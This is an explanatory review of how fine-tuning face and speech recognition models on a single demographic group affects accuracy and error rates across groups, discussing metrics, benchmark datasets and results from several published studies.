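# Fine-Tuning a Recognition Model on One Demographic Group: Effects on Accuracy and Errors Across Groups

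## Recognition models, fine-tuning and how groups are compared

Face recognition models estimate whether two photographs show the same person, and speech recognition models turn recorded speech into text. Developers usually train such a model on a broad mix of people, then often fine-tune it, which means training it further, on data from one demographic group, such as the residents of one country, speakers of one dialect, or children. The group that supplies this data is called the trained group. Developers fine-tune to raise accuracy in the trained group, but doing so can also change accuracy in every other group, sometimes for the worse. Training on group A may lower accuracy in group B more than training on B lowers it in A. How large such an effect looks depends partly on how the model reaches its decisions and how experimenters count its mistakes.

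### From a photograph to a decision

A face recogniser first locates the face in an image, then aligns it and crops it to a standard size. A neural network converts the cropped image into an embedding, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates. The networks in *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) turn each image of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers. Training adjusts the network so that embeddings of the same person lie close together and embeddings of different people lie far apart.

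Verification means comparing two embeddings to decide whether they belong to the same person. Software computes a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and declares a match when the score exceeds a threshold. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of passport control, where one embedding comes from the photograph on the passport chip and the other from a live picture. The network produces only the embeddings, and whoever sets the threshold decides how similar they must be to count as a match.

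The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly declares a match, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs of the same person that it wrongly rejects. If 10 of 10,000 pairs of different people score above the threshold, the false match rate is 0.1%. If 40 of 1,000 same-person pairs score below it, the false non-match rate is 4%. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so neither rate means much alone. Testers often choose the threshold that produces a given false match rate and report the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts at that threshold. In this example, that share is 96% at a false match rate of 0.1%. Real systems use strict thresholds. In *FRTE Demographics*, the US standards agency NIST compares false matches after setting each algorithm's threshold to allow three false matches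 per 100,000 comparisons overall.

Many academic studies instead report accuracy, the share of test pairs that the system classifies correctly. When a test contains equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, accuracy equals 100% minus the average of the two error rates. An accuracy of 95% could then mean 2% false matches and 8% false non-matches, or the reverse, and a passport gate with 8% false matches would be useless. Overall accuracy can also hide differences between groups. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) reports that four algorithms showed little or no difference in overall accuracy between Caucasian and East Asian faces, but that all four showed a clear difference at low false match rates.

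Testers score speech recognisers without a threshold of this kind. They compare the output with a correct transcript and compute the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words actually spoken. Suppose a speaker says "please turn the kitchen light off" and the output is "turn the chicken light off now". The recogniser dropped "please", replaced "kitchen" with "chicken" and added "now", which makes three errors in six words, or 50%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. It also depends on what people said and how they were recorded, so two groups' rates can differ because of noisier microphones or harder sentences as well as the way the groups speak.

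### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A network's behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, a program runs small batches of examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts each weight in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The slope is the rate at which the error changes as a weight increases, and the learning rate controls how far each training step moves that weight. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a large, general data set. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a smaller, more specific data set.

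Developers can update the whole network, only its last layer, or only small modules added while the original weights stay fixed. Updating the whole network gives the most freedom to fit the new data, but also to disrupt what the pretrained model could already do. Added modules can be removed to recover the original model. None of these methods confines the change to the group used for training. Every face or voice passes through the same updated layers or modules, so a change that alters the output for group A can also alter it for group B.

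The learning rate and the number of passes through the data control how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights from their pretrained values. More passes at a higher rate can move them further and increase the risk of forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier data that later training causes. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, started pretraining at a learning rate of 0.1 and cut it tenfold twice, to 0.001. When they later adapted the network to another racial group, they used 0.005 and then 0.001, close to the final pretraining rate. They mixed the new group's images with Caucasian ones, so this was not fine-tuning on a single group. Two experiments described as "fine-tuning on group A" can differ a great deal in how far they move the weights.

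Training from scratch on one group differs from fine-tuning because the weights start out random and all the training data comes from that group. For example, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, trained separate models on 7,000 people from each of four racial groups, with 50 passes through the data. If such a model does badly on another group, the cause can't be the loss of an earlier ability. The result indicates how far features learned from one group carry over to another. A fine-tuned model's results also depend on the abilities already present in the pretrained model, which may survive fine-tuning.

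### Reading a cross-group table

Both kinds of experiment usually produce a cross-group table, with a row for each training group and a column for each test group. The invented example below shows accuracies in per cent and has an extra row for the pretrained model.

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 96 | 90 |
| Fine-tuned on A | 97 | 86 |
| Fine-tuned on B | 95 | 94 |

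Subtracting the pretrained row from the other rows gives the effects of fine-tuning. Training on A raises A's result by one point and lowers B's by four, while training on B raises B's by four and lowers A's by one. A single figure for the gap combines two separate effects, the gain in the trained group and the change in the other group. After training on A, the gap is 11 points, of which six were there before fine-tuning, one comes from A's improvement and four come from B's decline.

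The pretrained row matters just as much for the asymmetry. In the two fine-tuned rows, the untrained groups are nine points apart, at 86 and 95. Six of those points separated A from B before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning accounts for three.

Tables of models trained from scratch have no row for an earlier model, because none exists. In these tables, comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons along a row, because every model in a column is evaluated on the same test. A comparison along a row mixes the effect of training with any difference in difficulty between the two tests, and group B's photographs may be harder to match.

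### When measures of the gap disagree

In the invented table, training on A raises B's error rate from 10% to 14%, a relative increase of 40%. Training on B raises A's error rate from 4% to 5%, a relative increase of 25%. B's increase is four times as large as A's in percentage points, but only 1.6 times as large in relative terms. A gap between groups can even grow by one measure and shrink by the other. The next table gives invented error rates for four groups before fine-tuning and after each of two kinds of fine-tuning.

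| | Error rates (%) | Highest minus lowest (points) | Highest divided by lowest | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 5, 8, 8, 11 | 6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned model X | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 4 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned model Y | 9, 9, 14, 14 | 5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Model X has lower error rates for all four groups. The difference between the highest and lowest rates shrank, and so did the standard deviation, which measures how widely the four rates scatter around their average. But the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest more than doubled, because the best group's rate fell almost to zero. Model Y has higher error rates for all four groups, yet the difference and the ratio both fell, while the standard deviation rose.

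Published results show the same pattern. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network with two different training objectives on racially balanced data. Switching to the stronger objective reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across four groups from 1.38 to 1.11 points but raised the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest from 1.51 to 1.65. Standard deviations are also not always comparable between papers. Wang and Deng report 0.93 for one of their own models, while Bultygov and colleagues report 0.63 for the same four accuracies. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by four before taking the square root gives 0.63, and dividing by three gives 0.73, so 0.93 appears to be a mistake.

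Each measure has its own weakness. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, examined error rates from 126 algorithms and point out that a ratio has no value when some group has no errors. Differences in points have another defect. False match rates are so much smaller than false non-match rates that a score which adds up the differences in both barely registers false matches at all. Howard and colleagues prefer the Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income inequality. For K groups with error rates e and average ē it is

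G = Σ|eᵢ − eⱼ| ÷ (2K²ē)

with the sum running over all pairs of groups. Zero means equality. In the table above it goes from 0.14 to 0.25 for model X and to 0.11 for model Y, so it moves with the ratio.

A relative measure of this kind can make a poor system look good. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) had general-purpose AI models rate the similarity of faces. One model with an error rate of about 34% had a Gini coefficient of 0.059 across ethnic groups, better than the 0.092 of a model with an error rate of 5%. The only way to avoid being misled is to check every group's error rate before and after fine-tuning.

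### RFW and BUPT-Balancedface

Much of the research on race in face recognition uses a test set called Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW) and a training set called BUPT-Balancedface. Each has four parts, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian.

Wang and colleagues built RFW from MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs. RFW holds 40,607 images, roughly 10,000 per group, and the number of people in each group ranges from 2,492 (Asian) to 2,995 (African). They selected the Asian and Indian groups by the nationality listed in Freebase, an online database. For the African and Caucasian groups, they used Face++, a commercial service that estimates race from a face. They kept a person only if most of that person's images received the same estimate, and they checked some low-confidence images by hand. They also removed people who appear in two common training sets, CASIA-WebFace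 and VGGFace2. The test faces may still be in the training data of a model pretrained on MS-Celeb-1M, unless its developers removed them.

The usual test, RFW, has 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs per group. Wang and colleagues picked difficult pairs, photographs of one person that look unlike each other and photographs of different people that look alike, because good systems would otherwise all score near 100% and could not be compared. They chose the pairs by cosine similarity, but according to *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (2024), the exact procedure for the non-matching pairs is unknown. Wang and colleagues maintain that the pairs are fair across groups, citing similar distributions of pose and age difference. In *MixFairFace*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) object that selecting pairs with a baseline model hides part of the racial gap,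 and that the pairs cover little of the data and never match people from different groups. Comparing every image with every other within a group yields about 14,000 matching and 50 million non-matching pairs, a far better basis for measuring rare false matches.

A more serious problem for studies of fine-tuning is that the standard procedure finds the best threshold for each group separately, tuning it on some of the pairs and testing it on the rest. Suppose that pairs of different people in group A score around 0.1 and same-person pairs around 0.7, and that every score in group B is 0.15 higher. Thresholds of 0.40 for A and 0.55 for B give identical accuracy, but a shared threshold of 0.40 would produce many more false matches in B. Fine-tuning that raised all of B's scores in this way would therefore not change the accuracy figures. In the tests by Bultygov and colleagues, one model reached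 its highest RFW accuracy, 99.5%, on Asian faces, although at a shared threshold its false match rate for them was 7.7 times the rate for Caucasian faces. Linghu and colleagues call the separate thresholds "overly optimistic" and note that the standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 recommends a single one, but they still report results with separate thresholds so that readers can compare them with earlier work. RFW accuracy is best read as a measure of how well a model separates same-person pairs from different-person pairs within each group.

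Wang and Deng assembled BUPT-Balancedface, which contains 1.3 million images of 28,000 celebrities, 7,000 per group, none of whom appear in RFW. The labels again come from nationality and Face++. MS-Celeb-1M held only about 2,000 Indian and 5,000 Asian celebrities, so Wang and Deng downloaded more through Google. The groups have equal numbers of people but not of images. Gwilliam and colleagues count 275,095 Indian images and 326,484 Caucasian ones, and found that Asian and Indian faces fill more of the frame than the others. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* describes the quality of the Asian and Indian images as lower and less stable. The Asian and African parts therefore differ in their photographs as well as their people, so if training on one has different effects from training on the other, the photographs could be part of the reason.

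The racial labels are crude. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained classifiers on the labels of several face data sets and found that categories with equivalent names differ substantially between sets. They also ask where the four-way scheme would put people from the Middle East or the indigenous peoples of the Americas. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balacing Beyond Discrete Categories*, scored how closely faces resembled each category and found mislabelled and borderline people in all four groups. Broad categories can also hide a gap. In an example from Howard and colleagues, three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, but merging the first two leaves two groups with 10 each. Some newer test sets, such as the Brazilian *UFPR-PEs* (2026), use self-declared race. The four labels remain in use because so many experiments depend on RFW, whose "Asian" faces are those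 of celebrities assigned to that group by a nationality field.

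## Experiments that fine-tune face recognition networks on one group

None of the face studies below publishes a complete table comparing the pretrained network with copies fine-tuned on a single group, tested on every group. One ran the experiments needed for such a table on race but released no accuracy figures for the fine-tuned copies. Others measured only the group they trained on, or fine-tuned on a mixture of groups. Complete tables exist for networks trained from scratch, including those in work by Gwilliam and colleagues and in *Cross-Domain Similarity Learning for Face Recognition in Unseen Domains* (Faraki, Yu and colleagues, 2021), but they cannot show what a pretrained network forgets during fine-tuning.

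### Accuracy on two races before fine-tuning

Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, came closest to this design. They ran 36 experiments on four networks, 24 on race and 12 on age. They trained the smallest network, LightCNN-9, from scratch. The other three were pretrained on millions of celebrity photographs: LightCNN-29 on MS-Celeb-1M, and ResNet50 and SENet50 on both MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2. The two racial groups correspond to the Caucasian and African groups in RFW. Photographs of the Caucasian group came from CMU Multi-PIE, which has over 44,000 images of 336 people, and those of the African group came from MORPH, with over 52,000 images of 10,409 people. In each collection, 70% of the people went into the training set and the rest into the test set.

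The table gives the share of same-person pairs that LightCNN-9 accepted at a false match rate of 1%.

| LightCNN-9 trained from scratch on | Tested on Caucasian faces (%) | Tested on African faces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian faces | 79.2 | 34.3 |
| African faces | 28.9 | 84.3 |

Networks trained on the other group scored 50.3 points lower on Caucasian faces and 50.0 points lower on African faces than networks trained on the same group. But the two groups' photos came from different collections, so each network was tested either on the group and cameras it had trained on or on a different group and different cameras. Unfamiliar photographs could therefore account for part of both drops. The training sets also differ, with roughly 235 people and about 130 images of each in the Caucasian set, and about 7,300 people and five images of each in the African set.

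Nagpal and colleagues tried to separate the effect of race from that of photography by testing on RFW, whose photographs all come from the web. On its Caucasian faces, the network trained on African faces from MORPH performed about 22% worse than the one trained on Caucasian faces, and they conclude that race, not the data set, causes the drop. The evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The equivalent drop on Multi-PIE was 64%, so the photographs may well have contributed a good deal there. Without a matching RFW figure for African faces, the network trained on MORPH may also have been worse at web photographs of anyone.

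The starting row of a fine-tuning table lists the three pretrained networks' results, again as shares of same-person pairs accepted at a false match rate of 1%.

| Pretrained network | Multi-PIE, Caucasian (%) | MORPH, African (%) | RFW, Caucasian (%) | RFW, African (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 90.6 | 77.3 |
| SENet50 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 90.4 | 76.4 |
| LightCNN-29 | 96.5 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 58.2 |

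The starting gap for ResNet50 is 2.4 points on the controlled photographs and 13.3 points on RFW. An experiment on the controlled photographs could have detected only a small gain from fine-tuning, at most 1.3 points for Caucasian faces, but it could have detected a large loss. These networks are also several generations old. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, measured RFW accuracies of 99.3% on Caucasian faces and 98.3% on African faces for a newer network, although that network was trained on a version of MS-Celeb-1M that may have included some of the test faces.

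### A narrower region of the face

Nagpal and colleagues then fine-tuned each pretrained network twice, once on Caucasian faces and once on African faces, updating every layer, and tested each copy on both groups. These 12 experiments are the ones needed for a table comparing accuracy across groups, but the researchers published heat maps from them and no accuracy figures.

Nagpal and colleagues mapped where the networks responded to a face by taking the responses of the last convolutional layer, which form a coarse grid, and stretching that grid over the photograph. Before fine-tuning, ResNet50 and SENet50 responded to a circular region covering almost the whole face, whichever group the face belonged to. This region shrank to the nose and the centre of the face after fine-tuning on African faces, and to the eyes after fine-tuning on Caucasian faces. They infer that fine-tuning might reduce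 a network's ability to generalise, and recommend it only when the people to be recognised form a highly specific group.

The inference is plausible, because a network's accuracy on African faces should fall if those faces differ from one another in places it has stopped using. But a heat map shows where responses are strong, not how well they tell people apart, and a small region could still carry enough information. The description of the maps is also inconsistent. Nagpal and colleagues call the fine-tuned maps similar to those of the networks trained from scratch, yet they say the network trained from scratch on Caucasian faces takes a "holistic view" that emphasizes the edge of the face, rather than focusing on the eyes alone. The narrowing might reflect a small, uniform training set as much as race, because the Caucasian images show only about 235 people in controlled conditions.

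*Considering Race a Problem of Transfer Learning* (2018) reports a loss of accuracy after fine-tuning, though across photo collections rather than demographic groups. Four networks fine-tuned on one face collection scored 100% on its test images but 39% to 48% on a second collection, worse than before fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to over-fitting, which means learning details of the training images that do not carry over to others. In any experiment that draws its two groups from two collections, this effect could be mistaken for a racial one.

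### Fine-tuning on children

Nagpal and colleagues tested face recognition networks on different age groups without fine-tuning them, and their results show why developers might want to fine-tune. The pretrained ResNet50 and SENet50 accepted 81% to 83% of same-person pairs aged 15 to 32 but fewer than 45% of those aged 14 or under. LightCNN-29 accepted 30.5% of same-person pairs in the youngest group and 66.0% of those over 32.

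*Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017) fine-tuned FaceNet, a recogniser trained on adults, using only children's faces, with 3,294 photographs of 1,119 children aged 3 to 18. On a separate collection of children's photographs, the share of same-person pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.01% rose from 43.9% to 57.7%. The comparison covers only children, so it is unknown whether accuracy on adults fell.

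An alternative to fine-tuning on photographs of children is to include them in the general training data. Medvedev, Shadmand and Gonçalves (2023), in *Young Labeled Faces in the Wild (YLFW)*, trained the same network design with and without photographs of 2,000 children. The table shows false non-match rates at a false match rate of 1% for the networks whose general data came from a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M.

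| Test set | Without children in training (%) | With children in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 25.3 | 5.3 |
| LFW, general photographs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| CALFW, large age differences | 12.6 | 14.8 |
| CPLFW, large pose differences | 48.8 | 46.8 |
| AgeDB-30, 30-year age differences | 17.1 | 16.8 |

Errors on children fell by nearly four-fifths. Results on the other four tests, which consist mainly of adults, changed slightly in both directions, and the clearest loss was 2.2 points on CALFW. With VGGFace2 as the general data, errors on children fell less, from 43.0% to 28.7%, and the general results were again mixed. Keeping adults in the training data seems to have protected accuracy on adults, but Medvedev and colleagues did not fine-tune a network on children alone, so the size of this effect is unknown.

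### Moving a decision boundary with 16 photographs

A little fine-tuning can greatly change some apparent differences between groups. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of cricketers from eight countries. They grouped Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa as the Global North, and Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies as the Global South. They had only one photograph of each player, so they could not test verification. Instead, they tested whether software correctly labelled each player as male or female.

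Researchers fine-tuned Deepface, an open-source package, on either one or two photographs per gender and country, for a total of 16 or 32. They trained it for ten passes at a learning rate of 0.00001 and tested it on 40 men and 20 women from each country.

| Accuracy (%) | Men, North | Women, North | Men, South | Women, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 100 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned on 16 photographs | 86.0 | 100 | 91.3 | 88.8 |
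| Fine-tuned on 32 photographs | 93.3 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 80.4 |

The pretrained software labelled every man correctly because it labelled nearly everyone male, including 70% of the women from the South. With only two possible answers, any shift towards "female" raises accuracy for women and can lower it for men. For players from the North, fine-tuning on 16 photographs raised accuracy by 30 points for women and lowered it by 14 points for men. Because the test included twice as many men as women, overall accuracy barely changed, from 90.0% to 90.7%. For players from the South, it rose much more, from 76.7% to 90.4%.

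The version fine-tuned on 32 photographs also narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women on other people's faces, from 71.2 to 8.2 percentage points on CFD-India, a separate set of Indian faces, and from 39.1 to 10.6 on a set of American faces. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on a handful of images can reduce accuracy for a group that previously had no errors, although Jaiswal and colleagues trained on equal numbers of men and women rather than on a single group.

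*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026), a study of facial expression recognition, suggests why so few images can be enough. It examined five networks that had been trained on adults and performed poorly on children. It froze every layer that computes features and trained only a new linear classifier on children's faces, rather than fine-tuning the networks. Accuracy on children absent from training rose from 48–66% to 75–91%, and the network with the lowest original score went from 48% to 86%. The features already contained most of the information about children's expressions, but the old classifier's boundaries were in the wrong places.

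This may apply only partly to identity. A smile belongs to the same category in a child and an adult, so a new boundary can correct the labels. Verification has no such fixed categories, and its nearest equivalent to a boundary is the threshold. If two children's embeddings are almost identical, no threshold will separate them. Nagpal and colleagues found something similar when they plotted SENet50's features in two dimensions. Children formed a separate cluster from adults, but recognition within that cluster remained poor.

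### From Caucasian faces to other groups

Wang and colleagues started with a network trained on 468,139 images of 10,000 Caucasian people, rather than a general model like those in the experiments above. They adapted it in turn to Indian, Asian and African faces, using about 50,000 images of each. These images had no names attached, so the network had to learn without information about which photographs showed the same person.

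Their method, the information maximization adaptation network or IMAN, first groups the new images. It links any two whose cosine similarity exceeds a set value, treats each sufficiently large linked set as one person, discards the remaining images for the moment, and trains on these provisional identities. It then brings back all the images, Caucasian ones included, and minimises

loss = C + αD + β[H(O|X) − γH(O)]

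Here C is the identification error on the labelled Caucasian images, and D measures how far apart the two groups' features are in the network's last layers. The bracketed part uses the new group's images, X, and the identities the network assigns to them, O. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Lowering H(O|X) makes each assignment more confident, and raising H(O) prevents the network from assigning every face to the same person. The constants α, β and γ set the balance between the terms.

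The table shows RFW accuracy before adaptation and for the best version of the method.

| Accuracy (%) | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 94.78 | 90.48 | 86.27 | 85.13 |
| After adaptation to that group | not given | 94.15 | 91.15 | 91.42 |

Errors fell by 39% for Indian, 36% for Asian and 42% for African faces. The second row combines three networks, each tested only on the group it had adapted to, so it doesn't show, for example, how adapting to African faces changed results on Asian ones. Wang and colleagues also left the Caucasian cell blank for every adapted network. Large losses on Caucasian faces seem unlikely because Caucasian images remained in the training data, but this is only a guess. Every transfer started from Caucasian faces, so the results don't show whether adapting from another group to Caucasian faces would have caused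 larger or smaller losses.

### Unlabelled African and East Asian faces

Sevastopolsky, Malkov and colleagues (2022) did report changes in all four groups in *How to Boost Face Recognition with StyleGAN?*, but they used single-group data at an earlier stage of training. They collected five million mostly African and three million mostly East Asian faces, without names, from news videos on YouTube. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, to produce similar faces, and then trained a second network, the encoder, to convert a photograph into numbers from which the generator could recreate it. This taught the encoder the features of faces without teaching it who anyone was. They then trained the encoder to recognise people using the four equal groups of BUPT-Balancedface.

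They compared the results with those of a recogniser that skipped the first two stages. They also built a larger test, RB-WebFace, whose figures are the share of same-person pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Change in points after pretraining | Caucasian | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW accuracy, African faces first | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.54 | +0.40 |
| RFW accuracy, East Asian faces first | +0.38 | +0.67 | +0.95 | +0.55 |
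| RB-WebFace, African faces first | +2.76 | +3.47 | +2.00 | +2.03 |
| RB-WebFace, East Asian faces first | +3.05 | +3.88 | +1.84 | +2.01 |

Every group gained every time, including the groups that were not the target. Surprisingly, African faces gained more from East Asian pretraining than from African pretraining on both tests, even though Sevastopolsky and colleagues chose which stage of each training run to report by its accuracy on African faces in RFW. On RB-WebFace, Asian faces gained slightly more from African pretraining. These differences are small, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the mix of unlabelled faces can tune performance for particular ethnicities.

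Combining both collections gave the largest improvement on RB-WebFace, 4.8 points for African faces and 2.2 for Asian faces. But the number of missed pairs fell by nearly the same proportion in all four groups, 36% to 39%. Using only 1% of the unlabelled images produced more than three-quarters of the gain for African faces. Both results suggest that the improvement came from seeing more faces in general, not from anything specific to the group.

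The order of training matters when comparing this study with fine-tuning on one group. The study used single-group data first and balanced data last, so the final stage could correct any imbalance. In fine-tuning, the single-group data comes last, so no later stage can restore accuracy on the other groups.

### General-purpose models in 2025 and 2026

Recent fairness studies of dedicated face networks tend to change the original training data rather than fine-tune a trained network. *Frequency Matters* (2025) produced biased networks by leaving out one of the four groups in BUPT-Balancedface, while Linghu and colleagues trained on all four. Fine-tuning experiments have moved towards large general-purpose image models and large image-text models.

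Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros (2024), in *FRoundation*, fine-tuned two foundation models, CLIP and DINOv2, for face recognition. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction BA, so that the adapted layer uses W₀ + BA. Because the matrices B and A are much thinner than W₀, there are few parameters to train. Fine-tuning on CASIA-WebFace raised average accuracy on five standard tests from 82.6% to 92.1% for the smallest CLIP model and from 64.7% to 90.9% for the smallest DINOv2 model.

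On RFW, they found slightly higher bias in certain settings than in networks trained from scratch. This compares two ways of building a recogniser, so it does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning on either model. According to Wang and colleagues, CASIA-WebFace is 84.5% Caucasian and 2.6% Asian, so fine-tuning on a supposedly general face collection can be close to fine-tuning on one group.

Two later projects studied the same models. Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros (2025) warn in *Trade-offs in Cross-Domain Generalization of Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Biometric Applications* that CLIP may become over-specialised when fine-tuned for face recognition or for detecting faked faces, but they mean that it may get worse at other visual tasks, not at recognising other demographic groups. *IJCB-AFMFR 2026* (Chettaoui, Ozgur and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which four teams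 adapted CLIP using only computer-generated faces. Updating the whole network worked best with about three million images, and a variant of LoRA worked best with 250,000. The organisers tested every entry on RFW's four groups but did not use those results in the ranking, and the competition compared fine-tuning methods, not groups to fine-tune on.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel give results for all four groups before and after fine-tuning, for models that answer questions about images in words. They showed each model two RFW photographs and asked whether both were of the same person. FaceLLM-8B is a version of the general model InternVL3-8B fine-tuned on material about faces.

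| RFW accuracy (%) | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 64.4 | 63.1 | 66.4 | 64.0 |
| FaceLLM-8B | 66.0 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 66.0 |

Accuracy rose for all four groups, most for Asian faces (3.7 points) and least for African faces (1.6 points). The gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from 3.3 to 2.8 points. But the model was fine-tuned to understand faces in general, not to recognise one group. Both models also get so many pairs wrong that the gaps are weak evidence about a usable recogniser. Guessing would score 50%, and the specialised network in the same comparison averaged 98.4%.

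## Experiments that fine-tune speech recognisers on one group

Fine-tuning experiments on speech recognisers provide the complete cross-group tables that the face studies lack. Most start from Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of speech and released in several sizes.

### Four groups of Dutch speakers

In *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025) fine-tuned Whisper large-v2 separately on speech from four groups in JASMIN-CGN, a corpus of Dutch recordings. They had about 25 hours of speech from native children and teenagers, 12 from non-native children, 12 from non-native adults and 9 from native speakers aged 65 and over. The recordings from each group include read speech and conversations with a machine.

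They divided each group's data into ten parts and trained ten times, holding back a different part for testing each time. Every run made five passes through the data at a constant learning rate of 0.00003, and they kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set. Another experiment pooled all four groups. The table gives the average percentage word error rate over the ten runs, with a column for each group tested.

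| Fine-tuned on | Native children | Non-native children | Non-native adults | Native elderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained) | 26.12 | 38.48 | 42.07 | 28.73 |
| Native children | 5.45 | 26.69 | 28.37 | 23.19 |
| Non-native children | 21.77 | 13.13 | 26.14 | 24.00 |
| Non-native adults | 24.27 | 27.57 | 14.01 | 24.14 |
| Native elderly | 23.09 | 29.24 | 28.19 | 9.11 |
| All four groups | 4.98 | 10.90 | 13.95 | 9.96 |

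Fine-tuning on a single group cut that group's errors by 79% for native children, 66% for non-native children, 67% for non-native adults and 68% for elderly speakers. The paper's abstract instead gives 81%, 72%, 67% and 65%, which match the all-data row.

No group lost accuracy when the model was fine-tuned on another group, but the gains were unequal. Fine-tuning on native children's speech cut the error rate for non-native adults by 13.7 points, from 42.07% to 28.37%, while fine-tuning on non-native adults' speech cut the rate for native children by only 1.9 points, from 26.12% to 24.27%. In all six pairs of groups, the group that started with the higher error rate gained more from the other group's data.

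Shekoufandeh and colleagues suggest that the non-native groups had more room to improve. But proportion alone can't explain the imbalance, which remains when each gain is divided by the starting error (33% for non-native adults and 7% for native children). The amount of data doesn't explain much either. The elderly group supplied the least speech, but fine-tuning on their speech helped non-native adults almost exactly as much as fine-tuning on native children's speech did.

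They also suggest that training carries over better across age groups than across degrees of nativeness, since data from non-native speakers helped the two native groups little. The table only weakly supports this. Native children gained 3.0 points from elderly native speakers' data but 4.4 from non-native children's data, and only data from their own group helped them much.

The large gains in the trained groups call for some caution because Shekoufandeh and colleagues describe dividing the data into ten parts but do not mention keeping each speaker's recordings together. A model may therefore have been tested on some of the voices it was trained on. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition*, did test on unfamiliar speakers. They left the speech networks unchanged and trained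 only a linear classifier to identify speech sounds, using one group of speakers at a time. Training on a group sometimes helped that group, but the same groups almost always did best or worst whatever the training data. In the Dutch table, by contrast, the trained group always does best. This difference may arise because updating a whole network can change far more than training a linear classifier can, though repeated voices might account for some of it.

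### When every group improves and the gap widens

The next table gives the gap between the Dutch groups, calculated from the error rates above.

| Fine-tuned on | Highest minus lowest error (points) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pretrained) | 16.0 | 1.6 |
| Native children | 22.9 | 5.2 |
| Non-native children | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Non-native adults | 13.6 | 2.0 |
| Native elderly | 20.1 | 3.2 |
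| All four groups | 9.0 | 2.8 |

Fine-tuning on native children reduced errors for every group but widened the gap between the best and worst groups from about 16 to 23 points. The gap grew because the error rate fell by 20.7 points for native children, who already had the lowest rate, and by only 13.7 points for non-native adults, who had the highest. A rule against any increase in the gap would rule out this model in favour of the pretrained one, which makes more errors for every group.

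Fine-tuning on either non-native group narrowed the range, and fine-tuning on all four groups narrowed it most, to 9 points. But all five fine-tuned models are less equal than the pretrained one when measured by the ratio of highest to lowest.

The pooled model has a lower error rate than the model trained on native children for every group, including native children. It also matches or beats the other single-group models, except on elderly speakers, where its error is 0.9 points higher than that of the model trained on them alone. Its results for that group varied by about 1.9 points between runs, so this difference may be due to chance. The comparison isn't quite fair to single-group training, because the pooled model was trained on more speech.

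In newer systems too, the gap between groups can widen while the average error rate falls. In *InterCorrect*, Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined Whisper to a language model through a small connecting layer, fine-tuned copies of that layer on 18 overlapping demographic groups, and merged the copies. They then added a correction for people who belong to two groups at once, such as a particular age group and a particular ethnicity. Their best version reduced the overall word error rate from 7.38% to 5.13%, but the range of error rates grew across age groups and across socioeconomic groups. They report results only for the merged models, so it is unknown how each group's copy affected accuracy for the other groups.

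### The style of the recordings

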